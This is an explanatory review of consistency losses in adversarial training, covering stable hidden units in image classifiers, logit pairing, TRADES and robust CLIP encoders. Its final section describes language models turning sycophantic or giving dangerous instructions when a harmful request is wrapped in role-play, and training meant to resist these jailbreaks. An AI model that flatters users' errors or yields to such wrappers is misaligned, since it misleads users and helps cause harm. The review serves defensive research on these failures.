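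In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 2 7B, a chat model much larger than GPT-2 Small, represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests. They compared its activations on 100 pairs of such requests and measured how much of the variation in the differences lay along a single direction. The share was 49% in the original chat model, 44% after adversarial training with attacks on the embeddings, and 54% after adversarial training with attacks on fourth-layer activations. In the last model, a second direction accounted for another 20%, compared with about 5% in the other two.

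Training with attacks on embeddings, the kind Elimadi used, therefore didn't concentrate this representation, while training with attacks on a hidden layer did. The original chat model didn't get the additional fine-tuning, so that fine-tuning alone could explain the drop from 49% to 44%. The two adversarially trained models are easier to compare, and their difference suggests that the effect of adversarial training on a model's features depends on where in the network the attack takes place.

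## The 2017 consistency loss and its effect on neurons

Ordinary adversarial training corrects only a network's output. After finding units whose responses matched the attacker's label instead of the picture, Dong and colleagues retrained the same three networks, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, with an extra penalty on a hidden layer, which they called a "consistent loss". The penalty grows when an image and its adversarial version have different representations. It was intended to make a bird-head unit respond to bird heads even in altered images.

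### Why correct outputs don't guarantee stable units

Dong and colleagues argued that supervising the output makes outputs change more smoothly as the image changes, but doesn't guarantee the same for the representation. In an invented example, a network computes its score for "bird" by adding the activations of two units:

| | Bird-head unit | Feather unit | Score for "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 4 | 0 | 4 |
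| Attacked photograph | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Both photographs get the same score, so a loss on the output does not penalize the difference between their representations, even though the bird-head unit no longer activates on a picture of a bird's head. The squared distance between the two representations is 4² + 4² = 32, so a penalty on that distance would capture the difference.

This shows only that adversarial training could leave units unstable. In practice, an attacker who can silence the bird-head unit will usually try to do so without activating another bird unit, and training against that attacker should stabilise the units too. Experiments are needed to measure how much the penalty adds.

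### Three terms

For an image x with correct label y and adversarial version x*, the loss is

$$L = \alpha\,\ell(y, f(x)) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell(y, f(x^*)) + \beta\,\|\phi(x) - \phi(x^*)\|_2^2$$

Here ℓ is the usual classification loss, f(x) is the network's output and φ(x) is the representation in the last convolutional layer. The first term trains the network on natural images, the second trains it on adversarial examples, and the third is the consistency loss.

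Dong and colleagues set α to 0.5 and β to 0.1. If the classification loss is 0.4 on a photograph and 2.0 on its adversarial version, and the squared distance between their representations is 12, the total loss is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.4. Half of that comes from the consistency loss. A network could reduce the consistency loss to zero by giving every image the same representation, but then it couldn't tell the classes apart and the two classification losses would be large.

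They started from the trained networks and continued training on ImageNet. To make each adversarial example, they took ten signed-gradient steps toward a wrong class y*:

$$x^*_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(x^*_{t-1} - \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(y^*, f(x^*_{t-1}))\right)$$

The minus sign is there because the attacker wants a low loss for the wrong class. The clipping only keeps pixel values between 0 and 255. Unlike PGD, this attack never projects the image back into a small neighbourhood of the original, so a pixel's value can change by as much as ten times ε.

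### One adversarial example for two jobs

The shorter paper from 2019 restates the aim as a min-max problem, in the style of Mądry and colleagues:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x^* \in S(x)} \ell(\theta, x^*, y) + \max_{x' \in S(x)} d\left(\phi_\theta(x), \phi_\theta(x')\right)\right]$$

S(x) is the set of permitted alterations of x, and d is a distance between representations. The first maximum looks for the alteration that most harms the output, and the second for the one that most disturbs the representation. They can be different images. Suppose an attacker has two options:

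| Alteration | Classification loss | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 12 |
| B | 0.5 | 30 |

The exact problem uses A for the first maximum and B for the second. Finding both requires two attacks per image, so Dong and colleagues ran only the first and used its result for both terms. They also restored the natural loss and the weights α and β, which gives the 2017 form of the loss. With the earlier numbers, the shortcut gives a total of 2.4, while two attacks would give 0.2 + 1.0 + 3.0 = 4.2.

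Dong and colleagues wanted the penalty because representations can change while outputs stay the same, but the shortcut applies it only to examples chosen to change the output. Training never searches for alterations like B. Srivastava and colleagues later designed attacks that target units' labels instead of the output, and this loss does not train a network to resist them.

The 2019 version also replaced the ten-step attack with one-step FGSM, which takes less compute but is riskier. Elimadi found that a language model resisted the one-step attack used in its training but not a ten-step attack.

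### Shrinking the features shrinks the penalty

Rescaling the features can lower the consistency loss without improving the network. Dividing all the features in the last convolutional layer by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but it divides the distance between any two representations by 10 and the squared distance by 100. In the example, the squared distance falls from 12 to 0.12, the penalty from 1.2 to 0.012, and the total loss from 2.4 to 1.212.

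This works because the output of a unit that sets negative sums to zero scales with its input. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the exact rule, which is to multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Max pooling doesn't interfere, since the largest value stays the largest. ResNet-18 needs a few more adjustments because skip connections also feed into the layer. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues had already used symmetries of this kind in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) to show that the same function can look arbitrarily "sharp", a property that other researchers had linked to poor generalisation.

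This change does not affect the measures of interpretability. The ratios r1 and r2 each divide one distance by another, so the factor of 10 cancels. Network Dissection sets each unit's threshold from that unit's own activations, so every label stays the same. A network could therefore avoid most of the penalty without any unit becoming a better detector.

It is unclear whether the retrained networks did this, because neither paper reports the size of the features before and after. A routine penalty on large weights would discourage it. Removing the incentive is safer, and *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Feature Separability* (2022) does so by scaling every representation to the same length and comparing only directions.

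The penalty also doesn't depend on how a change is distributed across units. If two representations differ by (3, 4), the squared distance is 25, and if a rotation turns that difference into (5, 0), it is still 25. Bau and colleagues removed 80% of a layer's distinct detectors by applying a random rotation, which would not change the consistency loss. So the loss encourages stable representations but not units that line up with concepts people can name, and any better alignment after training must have another cause.

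### The 2017 results

After retraining, Dong and colleagues repeated their audit. The ratio r1 measures an attacked image's relative distance from its own class, and r2 measures its relative distance from the attacker's target class.

| Network | r1 before | r1 after | r2 before | r2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| VGG-16 | 1.26 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.34 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

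Rescaling can't explain these changes, so the representations really did become more stable on the images tested.

A value of r1 slightly below 1 isn't surprising, because the validation set has 50 photographs per class and one of them is the attacked image's original. If the attack left the representation unchanged, the distance to the original would be zero and the other 49 distances would be ordinary, so r1 would be 49/50 = 0.98 (provided the average within the class leaves out each photograph's distance to itself). By this measure, the attack hardly moves the image away from its class.

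It still has some effect as measured by r2. The average r2 would be 1 for an unaffected image, and it is 0.08 to 0.13 lower in the retrained networks. This shortfall is 30% of the original one for VGG-16, 50% for AlexNet and 54% for ResNet-18.

The results for single units are similar. After retraining, the adversarial images that activated a unit most strongly mostly showed the same kinds of thing as the natural images that did. This held even for the units with the most specific preferences, which had followed the attacker's label before retraining. This is the paper's most direct evidence for the intended effect, because it concerns what units respond to and not only how far a whole representation moves.

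Retraining made the networks less accurate on natural photographs. Dong and colleagues put the cost at 1% to 4%, which is the drop in top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs whose true class is among the network's five best guesses. Top-1 accuracy, which counts only the best guess, fell further:

| Network | Top-1 before | Top-1 after | Drop | Top-5 before | Top-5 after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
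| AlexNet | 54.5% | 49.9% | 4.6 | 78.2% | 74.3% | 3.9 |
| VGG-16 | 68.2% | 62.8% | 5.4 | 88.3% | 84.6% | 3.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 66.4% | 64.2% | 2.1 | 87.1% | 85.8% | 1.4 |

These drawbacks are modest compared with those usually seen in adversarial training on ImageNet, partly because the defence provides only modest protection, as the accuracies under fresh attacks below show.

### Tracing a prediction back to units

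Dong and colleagues wanted stable units so that a person could use them to explain a prediction. To find the units behind one, they removed each unit i from the representation in turn and measured how much the output probabilities changed:

$$PD_i = \|g(\phi(x)) - g(\phi(x)_{\setminus i})\|_C^2, \qquad \|v\|_C^2 = v^T C v$$

Here g is the part of the network above the last convolutional layer, and C is the table of class similarities from the audit. The units with the largest values are the influential ones, and the images that activate them most strongly show what they supposedly detect.

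The similarity table is meant to give less weight to shifts between related classes, but its effect is small. If removing a unit moves 0.3 of the probability from tabby cat to van, PD is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. If it moves the same amount from tabby cat to Persian cat, whose similarity to tabby cat is 0.135, PD is 0.18 − 2 × 0.09 × 0.135 = 0.156.

In the main example, an attack makes VGG-16 classify a photograph of a bulbul, a songbird, as a moving van. Tracing the prediction reveals a unit that responds to birds. Since moving vans don't usually involve birds, a person can infer that something is wrong with the prediction.

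The method finds such contradictions only when the attack changes some units in the last convolutional layer and leaves others stable. If no units changed, the output would still be "bulbul" and there would be no error to explain. If the attack made every unit indicate a van, the explanation would agree with the wrong prediction. PD also squares the change, so a bird unit that lowered the van's probability can have the same score as a unit that the attack caused to raise it. Keeping the sign would show whether each unit supported or opposed the prediction.

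The examples are weak evidence that the retrained networks are easier to understand. There are only a few, and Dong and colleagues didn't test whether people could spot errors this way or whether they would do worse with the original networks.

### More texture units, and mixed results for objects

The 2019 paper measures units in two ways. Dong and colleagues first computed the consistency score, which is high when the images that activate a unit come from a few related classes. The averages for the last convolutional layer were:

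| Network | All images, before | All images, after | Adversarial only, before | Adversarial only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0162 | 0.0161 | 0.0116 | 0.0121 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0296 | 0.0287 | 0.0187 | 0.0220 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.0261 | 0.0251 | 0.0133 | 0.0206 |

The score on adversarial images rose by 4% for AlexNet, 18% for VGG-16 and 55% for ResNet-18. The overall score fell slightly for all three networks.

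The adversarial score doesn't measure whether a unit responds to the same thing in natural and attacked photographs. A unit that responded to birds in natural photographs and to vans in attacked ones would still score well, because vans resemble one another. The 2017 audit compared the two sets of images for each unit, but the 2019 paper drops that comparison.

The second measure is Network Dissection on natural and attacked versions of the Broden images. These are the shares of units that matched an object or a texture:

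| Network and images | Objects, before | Objects, after | Textures, before | Textures, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, natural | 17.2% | 16.4% | 13.3% | 20.7% |
| VGG-16, natural | 34.6% | 30.9% | 11.9% | 18.0% |
| ResNet-18, natural | 33.8% | 33.8% | 12.7% | 21.3% |
| AlexNet, attacked | 10.2% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 18.8% |
| VGG-16, attacked | 6.4% | 17.4% | 2.9% | 14.1% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 6.1% | 6.8% | 4.3% | 15.0% |

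Retraining with the consistency loss worked for VGG-16. Of the 512 units in the layer, the number that matched objects on attacked images rose from about 33 to 89. In ResNet-18 the number barely rose, from about 31 to 35, while 173 units matched objects on natural images. So four fifths of ResNet-18's object detectors still disappear under attack after retraining.

The share of ResNet-18's units that matched any concept on attacked images rose from 12.2% to 26.7%, and texture units contributed 10.7 of those 14.5 points. On natural images, all three networks gained texture units, and VGG-16 and AlexNet lost some object units. The share of units that matched parts fell from 10.2% to 8.6% in VGG-16 and from 6.6% to 4.3% in AlexNet, but rose from 4.3% to 6.8% in ResNet-18.

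Dong and colleagues conclude that the retrained units are more consistent when the images are adversarial. That's fair for the total number of labelled units, but it is a weaker result than their goal of units that reliably detect objects and parts. The table also counts units without tracking each one, so it can't show whether a "bird" unit on natural images is still a "bird" unit on attacked ones.

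This version also lost more accuracy on natural images. Top-1 accuracy fell from 54.6% to 43.9% for AlexNet, from 68.2% to 62.6% for VGG-16 and from 66.3% to 54.0% for ResNet-18.

### Old attacks on new networks

A network trained on adversarial examples needs to be tested with attacks made against that network. For the 2017 re-test, Dong and colleagues seem to have reused the 500,000 images from the original audit, since their accuracy table reports results on a single adversarial set for the networks before and after retraining, and they describe no new set. If so, the retrained networks faced a transfer attack, because the images were optimised against the original networks.

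They also ran FGSM against the retrained networks, which is a white-box attack, though a weak one. Its size here is on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The figures are top-1 accuracies after retraining:

| Network | Natural images | Reused adversarial images | FGSM, size 1 | FGSM, size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 49.9% | 41.4% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| VGG-16 | 62.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 10.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 64.2% | 46.4% | 20.7% | 3.6% |

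A size of 1 is the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. A single step of that size lowers the accuracy of AlexNet and ResNet-18 far more than the reused images do, and lowers VGG-16's by about the same amount as they do. At size 5, VGG-16 classifies only about one in ten photographs correctly, and the other two networks classify fewer than one in twenty correctly.

This matters for the results on representations, which presumably come from the same reused images. On these images, the retrained AlexNet keeps 83% of its accuracy on natural photographs and the other two networks keep more than 70% of theirs, so most of the attacks failed. When an attack fails, it's not surprising that the representation stays near its own class and the bird unit still responds to the bird. The informative cases are the images that still fool the retrained network, which Dong and colleagues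 don't report separately.

Experiments on a smaller scale show how flattering a transfer attack can be. Liu and JaJa (2018), in *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with and without a penalty on the distance between an image's features and those of its adversarial version. They then attacked it with 20 steps of PGD:

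| Training | Natural images | White-box attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 80.8% | 39.7% | 56.6% |
| Adversarial, with feature penalty | 79.5% | 44.3% | 56.4% |

The first network's accuracy is 17 points higher against a transfer attack than against the white-box attack. The penalty raises its accuracy by 4.5 points against the white-box attack but has no effect against the transfer attack. In a network three times as wide, the penalty adds 2.8 points against the white-box attack and 0.4 against the transfer attack. Testing only with transferred images could therefore miss the benefit of a consistency loss or overstate robustness.

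In 2019, Dong and colleagues fixed that problem by making new ImageNet examples for each network, but they made them with FGSM. Top-1 accuracy under this attack rose from 4.4% to 17.5% for AlexNet, from 8.6% to 25.6% for VGG-16 and from 4.4% to 27.6% for ResNet-18. Stronger attacks would probably lower these figures. In *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured a standard VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 29.2% under FGSM but 0.1% under PGD with the same perturbation limit. An adversarially trained copy scored 49.6% and 37.4%.

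The 2019 consistency scores also come from images made with FGSM, a one-step attack, whereas the attack on the Broden images took many steps. ResNet-18 improved most on the consistency scores but gained almost no object units on the Broden images. Training against one-step attacks may have protected it mainly from those attacks, although the two measures differ in other ways and its texture units did become much more stable.

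### The missing comparison

Unlike the originals, the retrained networks had extra training, saw adversarial examples with correct labels, and used the consistency loss. To isolate the effect of the consistency loss, Dong and colleagues would have needed to train the same networks with β set to 0. Neither paper includes that comparison, so neither shows that the consistency loss improved anything.

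Adversarial training may well have caused much of the pattern on natural Broden images. Chen and colleagues found more texture units and fewer object units in adversarially trained networks that had no consistency loss, so the loss may have nothing to do with it.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to the missing comparison, with stability as the outcome. They measured how much each unit's activation changes under attack relative to its original size, a ratio that rescaling doesn't affect. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, under PGD with a limit of 8/255, the average change was 1.88 times the original activation in the standard network and 0.66 times in an adversarially trained one. The second network had trained on natural and adversarial images in equal parts, much like the 2017 loss with α at 0.5 and β at 0. Supervising only the output therefore removed about two thirds of the instability,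 although Dong and colleagues were right that it doesn't guarantee stability.

Adding a penalty on the units' changes reduced them further. It helped accuracy a little, and only if Zhang and colleagues chose the right units:

| Units under the penalty | Natural images | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 37.4% |
| All, in the upper layers | 85.2% | 37.9% |
| A random tenth | 83.5% | 35.5% |
| The most sensitive tenth | 86.0% | 39.6% |

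The 2017 loss covers every unit in its layer, so the closest match is the second row, which shows a gain of half a point. The comparison is imperfect because the networks with the penalty kept their lower layers fixed during this training. Liu and JaJa found a larger benefit from penalising all the features in one late layer, so the size of the effect depends on the set-up. Neither study labelled the units with and without the penalty, so neither supports a claim about interpretability.

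Moshe, Fidel and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, used a consistency penalty without adversarial examples. They added random noise to photographs from a ten-class subset of ImageNet and penalised the resulting changes in activation throughout the network. They report that this produced better saliency maps than adversarial training did, judged by stability, faithfulness and simplicity. If that holds up, a consistency penalty can be useful by itself, at least for explanations in terms of pixels. The result doesn't show whether units match concepts any better. Their penalty also has the scaling problem. It divides each unit's average change by its average activation, then multiplies by the same average activation when adding up the units. The correction therefore cancels, and a hidden layer can again lower its share of the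 penalty by shrinking its activations.

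## Later consistency losses for classifiers, image encoders and language models

Since 2017, researchers have applied the idea behind Dong and colleagues' loss to larger classifiers, image encoders and language models. Their losses differ in four choices:

- which layer the loss matches
- how it measures the distance between the two responses
- whether both responses can change during training or one stays fixed as a target
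- whether the attacker looks for the input that most harms the output or the one that moves the two responses furthest apart

The 2017 loss penalized the squared distance between the last convolutional layer's representations of natural and adversarial examples. Both representations could change during training, and the adversarial examples were made by attacking the network's output. Most later losses were instead designed to make models more robust or better behaved, so there is much more evidence about accuracy than about features.

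### Pairing the class scores

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, moved the penalty from a hidden layer to the logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities:

$$L = J + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D\left(z(x_i), z(x_i^*)\right)$$

J is the classification loss on m photographs and their adversarial versions, z(x) is the list of logits for image x, and D is an L² loss, which grows with the squared differences between logits. The logits for the photographs and for their adversarial versions can both change during training. The adversarial versions are made with PGD, targeted at a chosen wrong class on ImageNet.

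Adversarial training teaches a network that a photograph of a cat and its altered version are both cats. Kannan and colleagues pointed out that it doesn't teach the network that these two images are more alike than photographs of two different cats. They expected logit pairing to add this information and lead to "better internal representations of the data", with logits that depend on meaningful features such as the position of a cat's ears. But they measured only accuracy. They suggested pairing hidden features in future work, though Dong and colleagues had already tried this.

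On ImageNet, accuracy under white-box attacks rose from 3.9% with adversarial training alone to 27.9% with logit pairing. Accuracy rose much less on simpler images, from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN.

One of their controls gave a reason for doubt. It used no adversarial examples in training, but paired random unaltered images, usually from different classes, and penalized differences between their logits. A 3 and a 7 shouldn't have the same logits, yet this network was 39.1% accurate under attack on SVHN, not far below adversarial training. The easiest way to reduce such a penalty is to shrink all the logits, and penalizing their size directly worked slightly better on MNIST, reaching 86.4% accuracy under attack.

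### Logit pairing under stronger attacks

Kannan and colleagues had used at most ten attack steps on ImageNet. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran up to 1,000 steps against the released ImageNet network, with the same limit of 16/255 on the change to each pixel value. The network's accuracy was 0.6%, and it assigned 98.6% of the images to the attacker's chosen class.

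Kannan and colleagues accepted the new result for the network they had released, but pointed out that their published figures, including the 27.9%, came from other networks. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues add in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) that the released network's classification loss had covered only unaltered images, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended a mixture of unaltered and adversarial images.

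Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye also found that the loss around test images was sometimes bumpier after logit pairing. An attack that follows the gradient can stall on a bump, even when a more harmful alteration lies further on. A consistency penalty may encourage these bumps, because when the training attack stalls, the original and altered images get similar logits and the penalty is low, even if a harmful alteration exists.

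Mosbach and colleagues made the comparison that is missing from the 2017 and 2019 papers by Dong and colleagues, training the same networks with and without the pairing term. They also tried many step sizes and restarted the attack from up to 10,000 random points on MNIST and 100 on the other datasets. The table gives accuracy under their strongest attack:

| Dataset and share of adversarial training images | Without pairing | With pairing |
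|---|---|---|
| MNIST, half | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| MNIST, all | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, half | 7.3% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10, all | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, half | 9.4% | 13.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, all | 16.3% | 16.5% |

Pairing added between 1.7 and 4.1 percentage points of accuracy when half the training images were adversarial, but gave no reliable gain when all of them were. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance. On Tiny ImageNet, training only on adversarial images helped more than adding the pairing term to a mixture of natural and adversarial images. A model trained by pairing random images had 62.4% accuracy on MNIST under the usual attack but only 4.1% under the strongest one.

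The same problem affects claims that a consistency loss stabilises features, since units look stable when the attack used for testing stalls.

### Attacking the distance itself

Dong and colleagues had wanted to train against the alteration that most disturbs the representation, but skipped that search to save computation. TRADES, a method from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, carries out such a search for the network's output probabilities:

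$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ell\left(p_\theta(x), y\right) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x' \in S(x)} d\left(p_\theta(x), p_\theta(x')\right)\right]$$

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities and d measures how much two such lists differ. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence as d, a standard way to compare probability distributions.

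The formula follows from splitting a network's errors under attack into two parts. The network misclassifies some images even without an attack (natural error). It classifies others correctly, but they lie close enough to a class boundary for a permitted change to push them across (boundary error). The first term of the loss reduces natural error, the second reduces boundary error, and λ sets the balance between them.

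During training, the attack first adds a little random noise to the photograph, because otherwise the two outputs would be identical and the gradient of their distance would be zero. It then takes ten PGD steps that increase the distance. The second term doesn't use the label, so it can also train the network on unlabelled photographs.

On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel value, the results for wide residual networks were:

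| Training | Accuracy, natural | Accuracy, 20-step attack | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 47.0% | 12.7% | 40.3% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 84.9% | 56.6% | 15.1% | 28.3% |

Boundary error here is natural accuracy minus accuracy under attack. TRADES lowered natural accuracy by 2.4 points and boundary error by 12 points. Its accuracy was still 56.4% after 1,000 attack steps, so it didn't fail under a longer attack as the released logit-pairing network did. Testing with more steps doesn't replace testing with many random restarts, but researchers still use TRADES as a standard comparison in 2026.

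An attack can change a network's logits without changing its probabilities. If it moves two logits from (5, 1) to (3, −1), the squared distance between the logit pairs is 8, but the probabilities stay at 98.2% and 1.8%, so TRADES does not penalise the change. Kannan and colleagues suspected that fixing the overall level of the logits helps training, even though that level does not affect the prediction.

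TRADES also doesn't directly constrain hidden layers, so a feather unit could replace a bird-head unit without penalty if the output probabilities stayed the same. Zhang, Xing and colleagues tested accuracy under many attacks, but they didn't test what individual units respond to.

### Whether hidden representations should stay still

Some newer methods return to hidden layers. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RoMA*, train a classifier that reads the raw bytes of a malicious program and names the hacking group behind it. Their loss has three parts:

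$$L = L_{AT} + \lambda_1 L_{AC} + \lambda_2 L_{AD}$$

L_AT is the classification loss on original and altered programs. L_AC is a contrastive loss on a compressed version of the hidden representation, and L_AD applies to the predicted probabilities. Contrastive losses pull related examples together and push unrelated ones apart. Pushing examples apart discourages a network from giving every input the same representation.

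Sun and colleagues report over 80% accuracy under PGD, more than twice that of the next-best method. That figure is for the whole method, which also includes a new way of generating adversarial examples, so it doesn't measure how much the consistency losses contribute. Their main claims are about accuracy and training time. It would also be hard to name features of raw program bytes the way Network Dissection names features of photographs.

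Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, question the goal itself. In their view, a network should give the same answer for an image and its altered version, but its internal response should be free to change in step with the input. If x′ is the altered image, h the representation at some layer, and μ a fraction between 0 and 1, their ideal is

$$h(x + \mu(x'-x)) - h(x) = \mu\left(h(x') - h(x)\right)$$

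Going a quarter of the way towards the altered image should change the representation by a quarter of the full amount. A representation that does not change at all also satisfies the equation, since both sides are zero. The ideal therefore allows the stability that Dong and colleagues wanted but does not require it.

Their evidence comes from images whose classification an attacker can flip with a very small change, under 0.8/255 per value in one experiment on CIFAR-10. Weakening the training attacks on those images barely affected the network's robustness, and a suitable strength improved its natural accuracy. They conclude that full-strength attacks on such images mostly add noise. This supports treating these images differently in training, but it is weak evidence about whether their hidden representations should move.

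The loss they actually use is computed from the network's predictions. Suppose the network gives two cropped or recoloured copies of a photograph probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 for "bird". It should then give an even blend of their adversarial versions a probability of 0.8. Hidden layers can meet this condition in many ways, so the loss encourages the proportional response only indirectly.

### Matching a frozen image encoder

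An image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for other models to use. CLIP, one of the most widely used, was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions to give matching images and text similar embeddings. To classify an image, a user embeds descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the image's. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which answer questions about images, feed CLIP's embedding to a language model.

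An earlier method, TeCoA, made CLIP more robust by adversarial training on the ImageNet classes. It compared only the directions of embeddings, so their lengths could drift. For example, the embeddings (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same direction, but the second gives a language model inputs twice as large. Training on one fixed list of classes could also distort the embeddings of images outside those classes.

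Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, used the original encoder as a fixed target instead. Their method, FARE, needs no labels:

$$L_{FARE} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \left\|\phi(z) - \phi_{org}(x)\right\|_2^2$$

φ is the encoder in training and φ_org a frozen copy of the original. The attacker looks for the altered image z whose embedding is furthest from the original embedding of the unaltered photograph. Since leaving the photograph unaltered is one of the attacker's options, the loss also limits how far ordinary embeddings can drift. Schlarmann and colleagues proved a matching limit for classification. If a photograph's original embedding has length 10 and the new one is at distance 1 from it, its cosine similarity to any caption changes by at most 0.2.

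They trained for two passes through ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP, then put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining anything else. Each score below is the average of two captioning and two question-answering tests. Captioning scores can exceed 100, so the averages are useful for comparison but aren't percentages.

| Encoder and training limit | Unaltered images | Attacks of 2/255 | Attacks of 4/255 |
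|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE did better than TeCoA at the same training limit in every column except one. The exception was in OpenFlamingo, where TeCoA trained at 2/255 scored 13.3 under the stronger attacks and FARE scored 11.9. But the methods differ in their labels, distance, target and attack, so the comparison can't show how much of FARE's advantage comes from freezing the target.

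*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) introduced a later method, QT-AFT, that again uses text to guide training. It too aims for robust classification rather than interpretable features. Schlarmann and colleagues likewise tested tasks and attacks, including false descriptions and jailbreaks. No published work seems to compare unit labels or SAE features before and after FARE.

### What a frozen target prevents and preserves

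A frozen target rules out two ways of lowering a consistency loss without making the network more stable, one of which is shrinking all the embeddings. In a made-up example, the original encoder gives a photograph the embedding (3, 4), and an attack changes the new encoder's embedding to (3, 0), at a squared distance of 16. If the target could change too, dividing every embedding by 10 would reduce this distance to 0.16. With the target frozen at (3, 4), shrinking the attacked embedding to (0.3, 0) increases the squared distance to 23.3.

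Collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same embedding, also results in a high loss. For two photographs with original embeddings of (3, 4) and (−3, 4), the best shared embedding is (0, 4), which is a squared distance of 9 from each original.

A frozen target also penalises rotation, which the 2017 loss ignores. Rotating the new encoder's embedding from (3, 4) to (5, 0) gives a squared distance of 20. Each component therefore has to keep roughly its original role, and the loss does not encourage clearer components if the original ones were hard to name.

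FARE also preserves the original encoder's mistakes. If that encoder gives a photograph of a wolf an embedding close to "husky", FARE trains the new encoder to do the same, even when someone alters the photograph. TRADES can reinforce an error too, because its second term keeps the prediction for the altered image close to the network's current prediction for the original. But its first term, which has no counterpart in FARE, pushes the prediction towards the correct label.

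The case is harder when part of the original embedding follows a faint, non-robust pattern. The new encoder can't reliably detect that pattern in an attacked image, so it can best match that part of the embedding by estimating it from visible features that usually occur with the pattern. Training might then make the same component depend on more recognisable features. This is only a prediction from the form of the loss, but running Network Dissection on both encoders could test it.

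### Plain and wrapped prompts

A language model that answers a plain question well can answer it badly when someone adds irrelevant text. It may agree with a user's mistaken opinion (sycophancy) or provide dangerous instructions because the request is part of a role-play (a common form of jailbreak). In the Google DeepMind study *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues trained models to treat prompts with such additions like the plain ones.

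Their activation consistency training (ACT) matches the residual stream, the running list of activations that each layer of a language model reads and adds to:

$$L_{ACT} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{wrapped}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{clean})\right\|_2^2\right]$$

The average covers every layer l and every token t in the longest ending that the two prompts share. θ₀ stands for the model's weights before this training, so the target is frozen. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), from earlier work by James Chua and colleagues, matches the output. The original model writes a reply y to the plain prompt, and training makes that reply more probable after the wrapped one. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the loss, which for one wrapped prompt is

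$$L_{BCT} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid p_{wrapped})$$

where π is the probability the model assigns to the reply. Neither method searches for the most harmful wrapper during training, as PGD does for images. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues prepared the wrapped prompts in advance and kept those where the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one. This selects for successful attacks on the output, but the prompts don't adapt as the model changes, unlike the attacks in Elimadi's training of GPT-2.

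Before training, the researchers tested whether matching activations could help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on wrapped questions and replaced its activations with those from the plain questions. The share of answers that avoided sycophancy rose from 49% to 86% when they replaced activations at every layer and position in the prompt, and to 65% when they replaced only one layer. Training with ACT raised the share to 64%, about two fifths of the gain from full replacement. ACT's gain was probably smaller partly because it matches activations only on the ending that the two prompts share, a limit the researchers set because training on all positions made the model unstable.

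ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy about equally, but differed on jailbreaks. The figures are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over two tests in each column:

| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

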